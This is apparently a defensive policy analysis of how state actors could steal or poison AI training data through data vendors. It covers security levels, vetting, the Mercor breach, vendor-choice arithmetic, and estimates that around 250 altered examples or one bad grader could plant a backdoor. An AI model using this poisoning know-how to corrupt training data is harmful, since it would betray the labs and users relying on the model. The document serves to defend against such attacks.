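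A reviewer should assume that 250 altered examples in shuffled, supervised data could be enough to create a simple backdoor, though the evidence suggests that a broad slant in preference data takes thousands. Ordinary quality targets are therefore a poor guide to security. A contract that tolerates faults in 1 per cent of examples would allow 200 bad ones in this delivery, which is harmless if they are honest mistakes but could be enough for a backdoor if one person chose them all.

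## Judging whether a vendor can withstand a state

If one person who controls 250 examples can plant a backdoor, a lab needs to know how hard it would be for a state to recruit that person or to break in and plant the backdoor itself. RAND's security levels are the obvious scale for this, although nobody appears to have published a version for companies that make training data. A reviewer can still use them by asking, for each attacker, what at the vendor would stop it.

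At SL2, patching software promptly and using hardware login keys and short-lived passwords provide much of the protection, but the vendor could still lose a year of specifications to one bribed project manager. For SL3, the vendor also has to prevent any one person from exporting a whole project or changing a grader unnoticed. For SL4, it has to prevent this even when the attacker is a state agency, which can coach candidates for the entry test and attack the vendor through its software suppliers.

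Each asset is only as secure as its worst-protected copy. A vendor might keep its graders in a locked repository but discuss them in a chat channel that every contractor on the project can search. RAND's list of attacks on labs, which Nevo reprints, includes attacks through less secure copies of sensitive data and through vendors with access to information. A specification is therefore no safer than it is at the vendor that received it.

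### What the SL5 draft asks of suppliers

The most detailed requirements are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a version 0.1 draft from the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group works with security staff from labs, data centres and government, and wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds guidance to a US government catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a missing measure was not necessarily rejected.

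A lab must first keep an inventory of its suppliers, recording what each one provides, which system uses it and how critical that system is. This is easy for a lab with a few dozen data vendors. But the inventory covers only direct suppliers, so in the earlier example it would list Larkfield but not the subcontractor in Chengdu.

The lab must also assess every supplier continuously against the same criteria. These include foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but only in the catalogue text that the draft quotes, and Thiergart and colleagues add no guidance on it. A vendor with 30,000 remote contractors can produce its shareholder register as easily as a small vendor can. Its workforce is much harder to assess because it changes so fast that most of the people described in an annual review would already have left. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose project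 tripled its workforce not long after she joined.

Flow-down means that the vendor's subcontractors accept the same security terms. The draft also extends the lab's checks to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. This might catch the Chengdu firm. Individual contractors are harder to check. The vendor can make all 30,000 of them accept a security clause before they log in, but it can't inspect their homes to see whether they follow it.

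The last supplier control is developer screening. The catalogue text calls for a list of everyone authorised to work on the product, and allows checks on their background, citizenship and nationality, and on who owns their employer. The draft's own guidance covers people with access to hardware development or critical components. A lab could reasonably count an RL environment as a critical component, since its grader shapes the model. The vendor would then have to name every engineer and expert who worked on it, and might object that a rival could use the list to recruit them.

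### Vetting and two-person rules

The draft sets five sensitivity levels for people, from staff with ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of model weights (SenL-5). Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. From SenL-3 up, people must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds interviews and notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions after people leave the organisation. The organisation rescreens everyone, every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

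Bianet reports that contractors at the big vendors usually get in by passing a video interview with an AI avatar, which scores the technical depth and pacing of their answers. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, but it selects for ability, which a well-trained state agent may have. Screening 30,000 people every 18 months would mean 20,000 checks a year, or about 80 every working day. Limits on second jobs would exclude many of the best contributors, because labs value surgeons and bankers who still work in their professions.

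Thiergart and colleagues leave some of the hardest questions open, including how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and whether employers can monitor staff closely enough under privacy laws in states like California, where Mercor is based. Remote work makes both problems worse because a contractor at home can photograph the screen or let someone else use the computer.

The draft also requires two authorised people to approve the most sensitive operations, and two to be present at all times in rooms that house protected systems. A vendor could not afford a second person for every annotation, but it could require one for a few actions: exporting a full project, changing a grader after review, editing logs and releasing a delivery. Each of Larkfield's six administrators can currently do any of these alone.

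All these controls protect assets held by labs. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that outside data may be poisoned and require labs to isolate and screen it on arrival, but they wrote no control specifically for the companies that make it. The draft doesn't give a sensitivity level for the author of a grader, explain how to protect a specification after it leaves the lab, or provide for contractors who rate a model's answers on the lab's own platform. Under a strict reading, such contractors are ruled out because the SL5 network has no outside connections. A doctor rating answers, for example, would have to come to a secure site, or the lab would have to export the answers.

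### The Mercor breach

The best evidence of how secure large vendors are today comes from a data breach at Mercor that began with another company's software, LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. In late March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and cites a security firm's estimate that programmers normally download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

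On 30 March, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed the next day that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. The company told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. It did not confirm that anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

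The remaining details rely mostly on the attackers' claims. Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nobody has publicly explained how the gang got the data, though researchers at the security firm Wiz thought that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. The amount of data is a poor guide to its value. Nolan compares four terabytes to about 4,000 hours of video, so it could consist entirely of 8,000 half-hour job interviews and include no lab specifications.

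Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on Meta's projects could not log paid hours and got no direct explanation, according to Claw Times, a site relaying WIRED's reporting. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic did not comment to WIRED, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating.

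Contractors sued Mercor over the breach. The Next Web describes one class action covering more than 40,000 people, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) counts at least seven suits by 23 April. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. If they are right, the monitoring that should help Mercor catch dishonest workers also produced data that an intelligence service would want. Mercor called the claims speculative and strongly disputed them. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for clients, said in *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) on 9 April that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general. Public reports found by late November mention no ruling in these cases and no published forensic findings.

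Mercor's revenue nevertheless rose 70 per cent to $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of a leaked financial document, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Meta's suspension was still in force in late July. Earlier that month, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported talks that would double the company's value. In November it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026). A vendor deciding how much to spend on security could conclude that a serious breach means losing one large customer and paying some legal fees.

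Mercor was breached by criminals who, at least at first, were not targeting it in particular. On RAND's scale, they were roughly SL2 attackers, and an SL3 gang then exploited the breach. One breach is not a full assessment of Mercor's security, and thousands of other companies ran the same bad code. Still, it would be hard to argue that Mercor could have withstood a state agency that March.

A state might also have breached Mercor already. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, suggests that more skilled hackers than Lapsus$ may have been after the same data, though he calls this speculation. Or a state might have bought the stolen data, which was allegedly on sale for $1 million on a non-exclusive basis. Mercor was paying its contractors more than that, over $1.5 million, every day to produce such work. Kannegieter doesn't know how much of the stolen data was valuable, so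 it may not have been worth the price.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, and this time the details are public. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the company accidentally published a master key in May, noticed, but failed to revoke it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to reach an internal system and take a token with full control of the company's code repositories. From there the attacker also stole two engineers' tokens.

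Under LiteLLM's two-person rule, one engineer starts a release and a special account locked to a device in the office normally approves it. But the week of the attack, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. A vendor's two-person rule therefore needs two people on separate devices, and no single administrator should be able to switch it off.

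### Leaks and borrowed identities at other vendors

Surge's leaked guidelines, described earlier, were not unusual. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. A stranger could therefore have altered the data by changing the instructions that annotators followed, without editing any examples directly.

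None of the leaks described here required the resources of a state, and some came from people who had permission to see the material. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela who labelled images for Scale posted pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner in private online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. In 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former employee, alleging that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers. Mercor said that it had never opened them.

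A vendor may also not know who its workers are. Inc. magazine reported that contributors on a Scale project for Google in 2023 and 2024 had submitted large quantities of gibberish and chatbot-written text. Scale said it removed such work before delivery. The weak identity checks that let in spammers looking for easy money would also let in someone with other aims.

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. Helpers in the United States keep the company laptops running in their homes so that the workers appear to be local. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, received an eight-and-a-half-year sentence in 2025 for a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 companies and earned over $17 million. In another case, according to the Justice Department, a conspirator abroad gained access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor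 that makes AI-powered equipment.

Interviews don't reliably stop North Korean workers from getting hired under false identities. KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms to resist such tricks, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, which he passed using a real person's stolen identity. KnowBe4 caught him only when his new company laptop began loading malware. These workers mostly want to earn wages for the regime, and none of these cases involved training data. But data vendors hire remotely, quickly and in large numbers, and many of their contractors never receive a company laptop on which the vendor could detect malware.

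### The arithmetic of a large workforce

Suppose a vendor has 30,000 workers, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a state's agent. The chance that none of them is an agent is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5 per cent. The vendor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of employing at least one agent, and would employ three on average.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but the workforce size is realistic. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor added 30,000 experts in 2025 and has more than 100,000 in its network. At the same rate, 100,000 people would include about ten agents. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance of at least one agent among 30,000 experts is still 26 per cent. That chance falls to 5 per cent at a rate of about 1 in 585,000.

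Screening helps, but false positives limit its value. If a check caught nine agents in ten, the expected number among 30,000 workers would fall from 3 to 0.3. But if it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest workers, the vendor would have to investigate about 300 of them to find two or three agents.

The independence assumption is certainly wrong. Agencies may place people in groups. If agents always came in fives at the same average rate, the chance of having any would drop to 45 per cent, but a vendor that had any would have at least five. Agencies also choose their targets and would rather recruit one administrator than a hundred annotators, so the average risk across the workforce understates the risk for the people with the most access.

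An agent in a workforce of 30,000 still has to get onto the right project and produce enough of its data for an attack to succeed. If 80 people share a delivery of 20,000 examples equally, each writes 250, which might be just enough for a simple backdoor. With 1,000 people, each writes 20. This complicates the usual advice to use a small, trusted team. A team of 20 is far less likely to include an agent than a workforce of 30,000, but each member would write 1,000 examples.

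### The case that a vendor could reach SL4 or SL5

A vendor could move its most sensitive work to one closed site with perhaps 100 carefully vetted people, no personal devices and no internet connection, instead of trying to make its whole workforce resistant to a state. Companies already label data this way for defence and intelligence agencies. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia firm that advertises American staff with security clearances, won a US contract in 2025 worth up to $708 million to label data for the agency that analyses satellite imagery.

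A lab could afford the wages. Mercor's experts average $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS, so 100 of them working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $22 million. If each task took ten hours, they could make 20,000 tasks a year at $1,110 each, within the $200 to $2,000 that labs already pay. A top-level US government background investigation costs more than $5,000, so comparable checks on all 100 would add about half a million dollars. Guards, shielded rooms and idle time would add to the cost, but a lab that already pays four or five times the normal price for exclusivity might accept that for its most important data.

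A vendor's site would be easier to secure than a lab's because it would mainly have to protect files and a few servers. Nevo expects SL5 data centres to require tens of billions of dollars and government help, largely because they have to train and run huge models securely. A vendor would still have to keep a model on site to test whether each task was hard enough, or send the tasks to the lab for testing.

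The same approach fails for a full-sized workforce. Investigating 30,000 people at $5,000 each would cost $150 million. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At its first-half revenue pace and its best recent margin of 33 per cent, it would have about $400 million a year left for everything else. Vetting would take more than a third of that, and Mercor would soon have to repeat it.

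### The case that it could not

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at the most advanced AI organisations does not reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The leading labs have more money and better security teams than their vendors, so a vendor with a few hundred employees seems unlikely to reach SL5 before they do.

Security clearances are a limited safeguard. Only the government can grant them, and an American company normally needs classified work before it can sponsor anyone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5 and suggest that labs may need government involvement. Cleared people can also betray secrets, as Edward Snowden did when he was a contractor.

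A supplier's mistake can expose even an intelligence agency. In October 2026 the FBI removed a contractor who had failed to install a security patch on a system that criminals then broke into. Winter and Satter, in *FBI removes Accenture contractor for alleged involvement in a data breach*, report that the hackers exposed thousands of employees' details, including descriptions of counterintelligence jobs and the home addresses of people who handle human sources. The system was a personnel platform, which the FBI presumably guarded less well than it would a secret network. Data vendors usually keep their own personnel records on this kind of platform, and those records are among the things a state most wants.

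The nature of the work is the hardest problem to fix. Labs want practising specialists from many fields and countries, and Mercor's chief executive says that demand is already three or four times what the company can supply. Few cardiologists would move to a secure site in Virginia for a year. Those who did would gradually lose the knowledge of current practice that the lab is paying for, and they would still know what the lab had asked for when they went home each evening.

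A well-run vendor could probably reach SL3 for its main files, and a small closed unit might reach SL4 for some projects if a government helped with vetting and threat intelligence. No vendor today seems able to reach SL5. A large marketplace of remote contractors is unlikely to reach even SL4 without fundamentally changing its business. A lab should therefore ask which part of the vendor will handle its order, because a certificate for the closed unit does not cover contractors working from home.

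### Why a secure vendor can still obey an order

A government can order administrators to open files they already have permission to access, so the order can succeed even if every security control works as designed.

In 2013, investigators wanted one customer's messages, reportedly Snowden's, from Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to give them the encryption keys that protected all of the service's roughly 400,000 users. He first supplied the keys on paper in tiny print, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. Levison then handed over the keys, so investigators got them without breaking Lavabit's encryption, and he closed the company. A gag order stopped him from telling his customers why.

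A two-person rule doesn't change this if both people live under the same government, since it can order both. Good logs record the access, but they won't help the lab if the vendor is forbidden to show them to anyone. The controls that help are those that leave the vendor unable to comply, for instance because it never holds a readable copy of the data.

RAND's list of attacks includes "organizational leverage", but the SL5 draft's list of attack routes covers insiders, supply chains, break-ins, hacking, leaked signals and hostile inputs, and doesn't mention legal demands on suppliers. That omission makes sense for an American lab worried about foreign spies. FOCI has the same slant, because it measures only foreign power over a company. An American vendor with American owners and cleared American staff would do well on it, even if its customer was a French lab worried about the US government.

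A vendor's security can therefore improve while more governments gain power over it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese AI developers. Even if Mercor fixed every weakness the March breach exposed, opening that office could give another government a way to reach its staff or threaten its sales. A reviewer needs two entries for each important asset, one for the strongest attacker it can resist and one for the governments that can order somebody to open or change it.

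One of the two entries can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose Larkfield took administrator access away from its six engineers in Bangalore and gave it to a cleared team at a closed site in Virginia. Hackers would have a much harder job, and India would lose its easiest way to reach the files. The US government would have the same legal power as before, but the people with access would now be a small group whose clearances, and therefore jobs, depend on its goodwill.

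## Limiting what a coerced vendor can reveal or change

A lab can limit what a vendor has when a government order arrives, even though it can't prevent the order. The options below run roughly from strongest to weakest against compelled disclosure. Buying the same work from two vendors comes last because it helps only against altered data and lets a second government read the lab's request.

### Making the data in-house

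A lab that writes its own tasks is no longer exposed to governments that could influence its data only through a vendor. The lab's own government can still serve orders on it, and a foreign state can still threaten an employee's relatives. Writing tasks in-house doesn't prevent alteration either, because an employee recruited by a state can write a bad grader as easily as a contractor can. But the lab chooses the reviewers, keeps the logs and knows where everyone works.

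The main cost is recruitment. Mercor keeps about a third of what its customers pay, so a lab that spends $30 million with a similar vendor could save about $10 million by hiring the same people at the same rates. The lab would have to use that saving to find, test, manage and run payroll for hundreds of specialists, many of whom it needs for only a few weeks. Hiring directly could make sense for cybersecurity or AI research, where the lab already employs experts, but probably not for cardiology.

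A lab that produces its training data in-house may still bring in a staffing agency if it is short of people. The agency then holds the experts' names, addresses and job descriptions, and a government could demand these from the agency just as it could from a data vendor.

### Working inside the lab's systems

The next strongest option is to have the vendor's staff work by remote desktop on systems that the lab runs, keeping no files on their own computers. The lab holds the encryption keys, decides what each account can open and records what people do. If a government demanded the project files from the vendor, the vendor would have only invoices, messages and staff records to hand over.

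The state could still order an employee to log in and photograph the screen, but this would be slow. If the lab lets each account open 20 tasks a day, copying a 5,000-task project through one account takes 250 days. The lab's logs might also show someone opening tasks outside their assignment.

This protects against compelled alteration mainly by limiting what managers and administrators can do. A worker can still submit a bad task, but nobody at the vendor can change a task after the lab has accepted it or delete the record of who wrote it. Larkfield's six administrators in Bangalore would lose the access that makes them worth coercing.

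OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) would be a useful starting point for a contract with a data vendor, although OpenAI wrote it for subcontractors in professional services. Subcontractors need a customer's written approval to move its data out of systems the customer manages. They must name everyone on the job 15 days before it starts and report staff changes within 24 hours. They need OpenAI's approval to use devices their company doesn't manage, to give another subcontractor access, or to let the named staff do similar work for another AI lab at the same time. These terms would be harder for a marketplace with 30,000 contributors to meet than for a 20-person team building one environment, which could comply.

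The lab has to pay for the platform and for people to support it. It also has to keep the platform separate from its training systems, because anyone who steals a contractor's password starts inside the lab's network. The arrangement is most likely to fail through exceptions. For example, an engineer who finds the remote desktop too slow might ask for a local copy and get one, which would leave the vendor with data it could be forced to hand over.

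### Why the vendor's own encryption does little

Encryption protects a file from people who don't have the key, but a government can send its order to someone who does. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), the company's standard terms for suppliers, require strong encryption for all the OpenAI data a supplier stores and a dedicated key management system, which the supplier runs. Encryption under this arrangement is a good defence if a laptop is stolen, but it didn't protect Lavabit from a court order and wouldn't protect a data vendor from one.

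European privacy regulators addressed a similar problem after the EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States in 2020, partly because of American surveillance. *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sets out which technical measures can protect personal data from the receiving country's government. Encryption can protect stored data if the foreign host never needs to read it and the host's government can't reach the keys. The board could not think of an effective technical measure for a foreign company that has to read the data to do its job. When the draft appeared, the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) warned that such transfers might have to stop.

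A data vendor is usually in that position, because its staff can't write or check a task without reading it. Storing the keys in another country may not help either. Kovács pointed out in *Feedback to the EDPB regarding Recommendations 01/2020*, a reply to the board's consultation, that an American order could force a company in Europe to give up its keys if the company is subject to the CLOUD Act.

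Confidential computing helps when software can do the work without people reading the data. A processor with this feature encrypts the computer's working memory with keys that stay inside the chip, so the machine's operator can't read data even while a program is using it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The lab releases the key to its data only after checking the fingerprint. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that customers ask infrastructure providers for this kind of proof.

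A vendor could use this to host a finished environment while preventing its administrators and its cloud company from reading the graders. If a government ordered the vendor to replace the software, the fingerprint would change and the lab would withhold the key. But the fingerprint only identifies the software that is running, so it can't reveal that an expert wrote a bad task. Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from current server chips with equipment costing under $1,000. A government that can send officers into the data centre could try the same.

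### Hiding the customer and splitting the order

A lab can make what a vendor knows less useful to a government by hiding who ordered the work and why. It can order through an intermediary, use a project code name and leave out the test results that prompted the order. A government that obtained the vendor's files would then learn, for example, that someone wants a model to be better at tax law, but not which lab's model is bad at it. A government that wanted to poison one lab's data would have to guess which orders to alter, or alter them all and risk discovery.

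The AI developer's identity is hard to keep secret. The vendor's finance staff may know who pays, and contractors who rate a model's answers can ask the model what it is called. An intermediary used to hide the developer's identity is another company that a government can order to reveal it. Hiding the data's purpose can also make the data worse, because an expert who doesn't know what the model gets wrong may write tasks it can already do.

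A lab can split an order so that each vendor gets only part of the specification. For an RL environment, one vendor could build the simulated software and another could write the tasks, while the lab writes the graders and assembles everything. No vendor would see the whole design, and nobody outside the lab could change both a task and how it is scored.

Splitting the work among vendors makes a complete leak less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose each of three vendors has an independent 10 per cent chance of receiving an order. Governments then have a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching all three, but a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one. Splitting is therefore a good way to protect a plan whose parts reveal little on their own. It is a worse defence against alteration, because one bad part may be enough to spoil the environment.

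The vendors also have to be independent in practice. If three vendors store their files with one American cloud company, the US government could seek all of the files from that company. Seald's *Schrems 2 final recommendations on supplementary measures* lists split processing among the measures that European regulators accept, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) requires that there be no evidence of the governments concerned working together to combine the parts. Labs would find it hard to show this for Britain and the United States.

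### Excluding places and deleting copies

A government's easiest way to reach the data is to give an order to someone on its territory, and excluding the country removes that option. OpenAI forbids suppliers from using staff in countries under comprehensive US sanctions, places where the State Department tells Americans not to travel, and areas of active armed conflict. When OpenAI published the terms, these rules excluded Russia but not China or India. A separate clause excludes China and other "countries of concern", but only for suppliers with access to bulk sensitive data about Americans or data related to the US government. A purchase of RL tasks would not normally involve either kind of data.

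Travel warnings reflect danger to visitors, and sanctions reflect American foreign policy, so both are poor guides to a government's power over a vendor. A lab would do better to use the list of ties and laws described earlier, and to exclude places only from particular tasks, because excluding them from all its work would lose it many good experts for little benefit. Exclusion fails when a worker hides their location or a subcontractor passes the work on, and it doesn't protect a worker whose family still lives in the excluded country.

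Deleting the vendor's copy after delivery protects against later government orders, but not against the use of copies a government has already taken. Deletion also conflicts with non-exclusive sales, so the lab may have to pay four or five times as much for exclusivity. Because deletion can destroy evidence of tampering, a lab should collect the drafts and the record of edits first.

Promises to delete data usually have exceptions. OpenAI's *Supplier DPA*, its data-processing agreement, requires a supplier to certify deletion but lets it keep data the law requires it to retain. The 2025 security terms let backups expire on the supplier's schedule. The 2026 terms for subcontractors set a default retention period of seven years for confidential data.

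A government can also have data preserved before a vendor deletes it. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) says the company keeps a user's data for up to 90 days after a valid US preservation request and can extend this by another 90. Prosecutors can send the same kind of request to a vendor's cloud host without going to a judge.

### Buying the same items twice

A lab can give the same items to vendors under different governments and compare the results. If only one government has ordered changes, its vendor's work should differ from the others'. This check works better the more often honest workers agree with each other.

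Suppose a lab pays two vendors to rate the same 20,000 items, and honest raters at the two agree 75 per cent of the time. If one vendor reverses 250 of its ratings, the two sets would disagree on about 5,100 items, only about 190 of which would have a reversed rating. The lab would have paid for two sets of ratings to narrow its search to a quarter of the items, fewer than 4 per cent of which have a reversed rating. A third vendor could break the ties, but it would add more cost and might be open to coercion by another government.

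Comparison works better for graders. Two teams can write graders from the same specification, and the lab can run both on the same model attempts. Competent graders for a task like repairing a program should nearly always agree, so there should be few enough disagreements for the lab to investigate each one. The method fails if both graders check only the final result and miss harm done along the way, as in Boisvert's experiment with the customer-service agent.

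The lab can save money by duplicating a random tenth of the order, provided the vendors don't know which tenth. That sample would contain about 25 of 250 altered items, but it would miss a single altered grader nine times out of ten.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies from seven other countries, describes a more elaborate comparison in which developers train models on different datasets or subsets for the same problem and look for the combinations that behave differently. The agencies acknowledge that the extra complexity and resources may make this impractical for lower-risk uses.

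### Contract terms under a secrecy order

A contract can't override a law that forbids the vendor to speak, but the terms differ in how much of their value survives.

| Term | What it gives the lab | Under a secrecy order |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of government demands | Time to object or move the work | Fails for that demand |
| Duty to contest | A legal challenge the vendor might otherwise skip | Survives where someone can hear the challenge, but the lab can't check |
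| Audit rights | Logs, staff lists and visits | The vendor may have to withhold the relevant logs |
| Flow-down | The same duties for subcontractors | Each duty is as weak as it is for the vendor |
| Notice of ownership changes | Warning that another government may gain power | Usually survives, because the order rarely covers a share sale |
| Termination | A way out | Survives, but the lab may not know it should leave |

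OpenAI requires suppliers to report a security incident within 48 hours, but defines an incident as "unauthorized" access, alteration or other interference. A supplier's lawyer could argue that copying files for a court is authorised and so need not be reported, and OpenAI's terms have no separate clause on government demands.

The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for exporting personal data contain wording that would close this gap. A recipient must tell its customer about a government demand or, if the law forbids this, use its best efforts to get the ban lifted. It must also check whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and hand over as little as the law permits. These terms are much more useful against an American subpoena than against an Indian section 69 order, which no judge reviews.

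Audit rights are more useful when the lab doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation. OpenAI can ask for a supplier's logs and inspect its records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards, but a lab that hosts the work on its own systems already has the logs.

What an ownership clause covers depends on its threshold. The only ownership warranty in OpenAI's supplier terms applies to the sensitive American data mentioned above and covers stakes of 50 per cent or more, so it would miss a stake like Meta's 49 per cent of Scale AI. A lab could ask for notice when an investor's stake reaches 10 per cent, and whenever an investor gains a board seat or a right to information. It should also require that notice before the sale closes, and the right to end the contract without giving a reason.

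Israel tried to get around secrecy orders. *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon required them to secretly signal, through payments to the Israeli government, that they had given Israeli data to foreign authorities under a gag order. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the amount corresponded to the foreign country's telephone prefix, so a disclosure to the United States (+1) meant a payment of 1,000 shekels and one to Italy (+39) meant 3,900. If the companies couldn't reveal even the country, they had to pay 100,000 shekels.

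Former American prosecutors thought the payments could violate a US secrecy order, and both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* reports that Microsoft lost the bid partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. A data vendor has far less bargaining power against its own government than Google does, and a lab should not ask it to take this risk. The vendor might also agree to the clause and then, with good reason, ignore it when the government issued an order.

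### Published statements that no order has arrived

Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and remove it if one arrives. Reddit omitted the statement from the transparency report it published in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers could suspect that Reddit had received an order, but its lawyers might also have advised removing the statement as a precaution.

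American rules prevent companies from publishing exact counts of the national security requests they receive. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* leaves these requests out of its main table because the government requires companies to report them separately in ranges. The permitted ranges start at zero, so a company that has received one order may publish a range that includes zero. In 2023 an appeals court upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter publish more precise figures. Courts have not settled whether they could make a company keep publishing a false statement.

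Other countries can ban a company from saying that it has received no secret requests. Australia forbids anyone to reveal whether a certain kind of warrant for journalists' data exists. In China, a company that pointedly stopped denying secret requests would take a serious risk.

A private statement with each delivery would be more useful to a lab than an annual public one. A named manager at the vendor could certify that no government had obtained or changed the lab's data. The contract would let the lab set aside any delivery that came without the certificate, and the vendor would not have to explain why it was missing. But a signed certificate is weak evidence, because the manager may not know about an order served on an administrator, or may lie out of fear.

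### What current guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise buyers to look at who owns and influences a supplier, to remember that both can change, and to consider whether data is stored or processed abroad. They suggest contract terms such as audit rights, separate storage locations, continuity requirements and limits on how the supplier uses the data. These measures are sensible, but the guidance doesn't cover suppliers that receive a lawful order or are barred from telling their customers about one.

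Sherman goes further on choosing suppliers. He recommends checking their ownership, country of incorporation and susceptibility to state influence, trying out new ones before relying on them, and reviewing all of them every quarter. But his checklist doesn't include legal orders, and his advice to avoid suppliers that adversarial foreign states may influence is little help to a lab whose vendor is subject to an ally's secrecy laws.

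Both approaches are meant to exclude unsuitable suppliers, and neither covers how to work with a good supplier whose government might coerce it. The bodies behind the Australian guidance include the US National Security Agency and South Korea's National Intelligence Service, and a buyer probably shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies for advice on resisting their own governments' powers.

### Choosing among three vendors

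Suppose an American lab wants 300 tasks that teach a model to defend computer networks. Each task puts the model in a simulated company network and asks it to find and fix a weakness. The grader checks that the weakness is gone and the network still works. The lab has offers from three invented vendors:

| Vendor | Ties | Working method | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgrove | Virginia company, all staff American and cleared | Its own closed site | $570,000 ($1,900 a task) |
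| Kalda | Estonian company, engineers in Estonia and Poland | Willing to use the lab's systems | $330,000 ($1,100 a task) |
| Redfern | Delaware company, engineers in Bangalore, subcontractor in Chengdu | Its own cloud account | $150,000 ($500 a task) |

The specification is sensitive because it shows which attacks the lab's model fails to stop. Altering it would be worse than leaking it, because a model that learned to overlook one kind of flaw could leave its users' networks open to whoever arranged the change.

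Redfern is cheap, but its engineers in Bangalore would hold everything, and India could order them to hand it over in secret. The Chengdu subcontractor poses a problem specific to this work, because since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and have barred people from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Whichever vendor it chooses, the lab should ask for flaws that are already public or that the vendor has planted in made-up software. Redfern won't use the lab's systems, so the lab can't do much to reduce the remaining risk.

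Using Ashgrove would not expose the lab to coercion by another government, and Ashgrove's closed site should resist hackers best. But Ashgrove would write both the tasks and the graders where the lab could not observe the work, and the lab would depend on Ashgrove's own reviewers to catch an engineer recruited by a government.

Estonia or Poland could coerce Kalda, but its engineers would see the tasks only through the lab's platform. The lab could also write the graders itself. Suppose Kalda then charges $800 a task, or $240,000 in all. Running the accounts costs $50,000, and the lab's engineers spend four hours on each grader at $150 an hour, which adds $180,000. The total is $470,000, which is $100,000 less than Ashgrove and $320,000 more than Redfern.

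If a poisoned environment would cost the lab $20 million in retraining and delay, the safer arrangement would recover its extra $320,000 cost by cutting the chance of that by 1.6 percentage points. Nobody can estimate this chance so precisely, but the lab can justify choosing Kalda over Redfern even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. That choice would also protect the specification, whose value isn't included in the $20 million.

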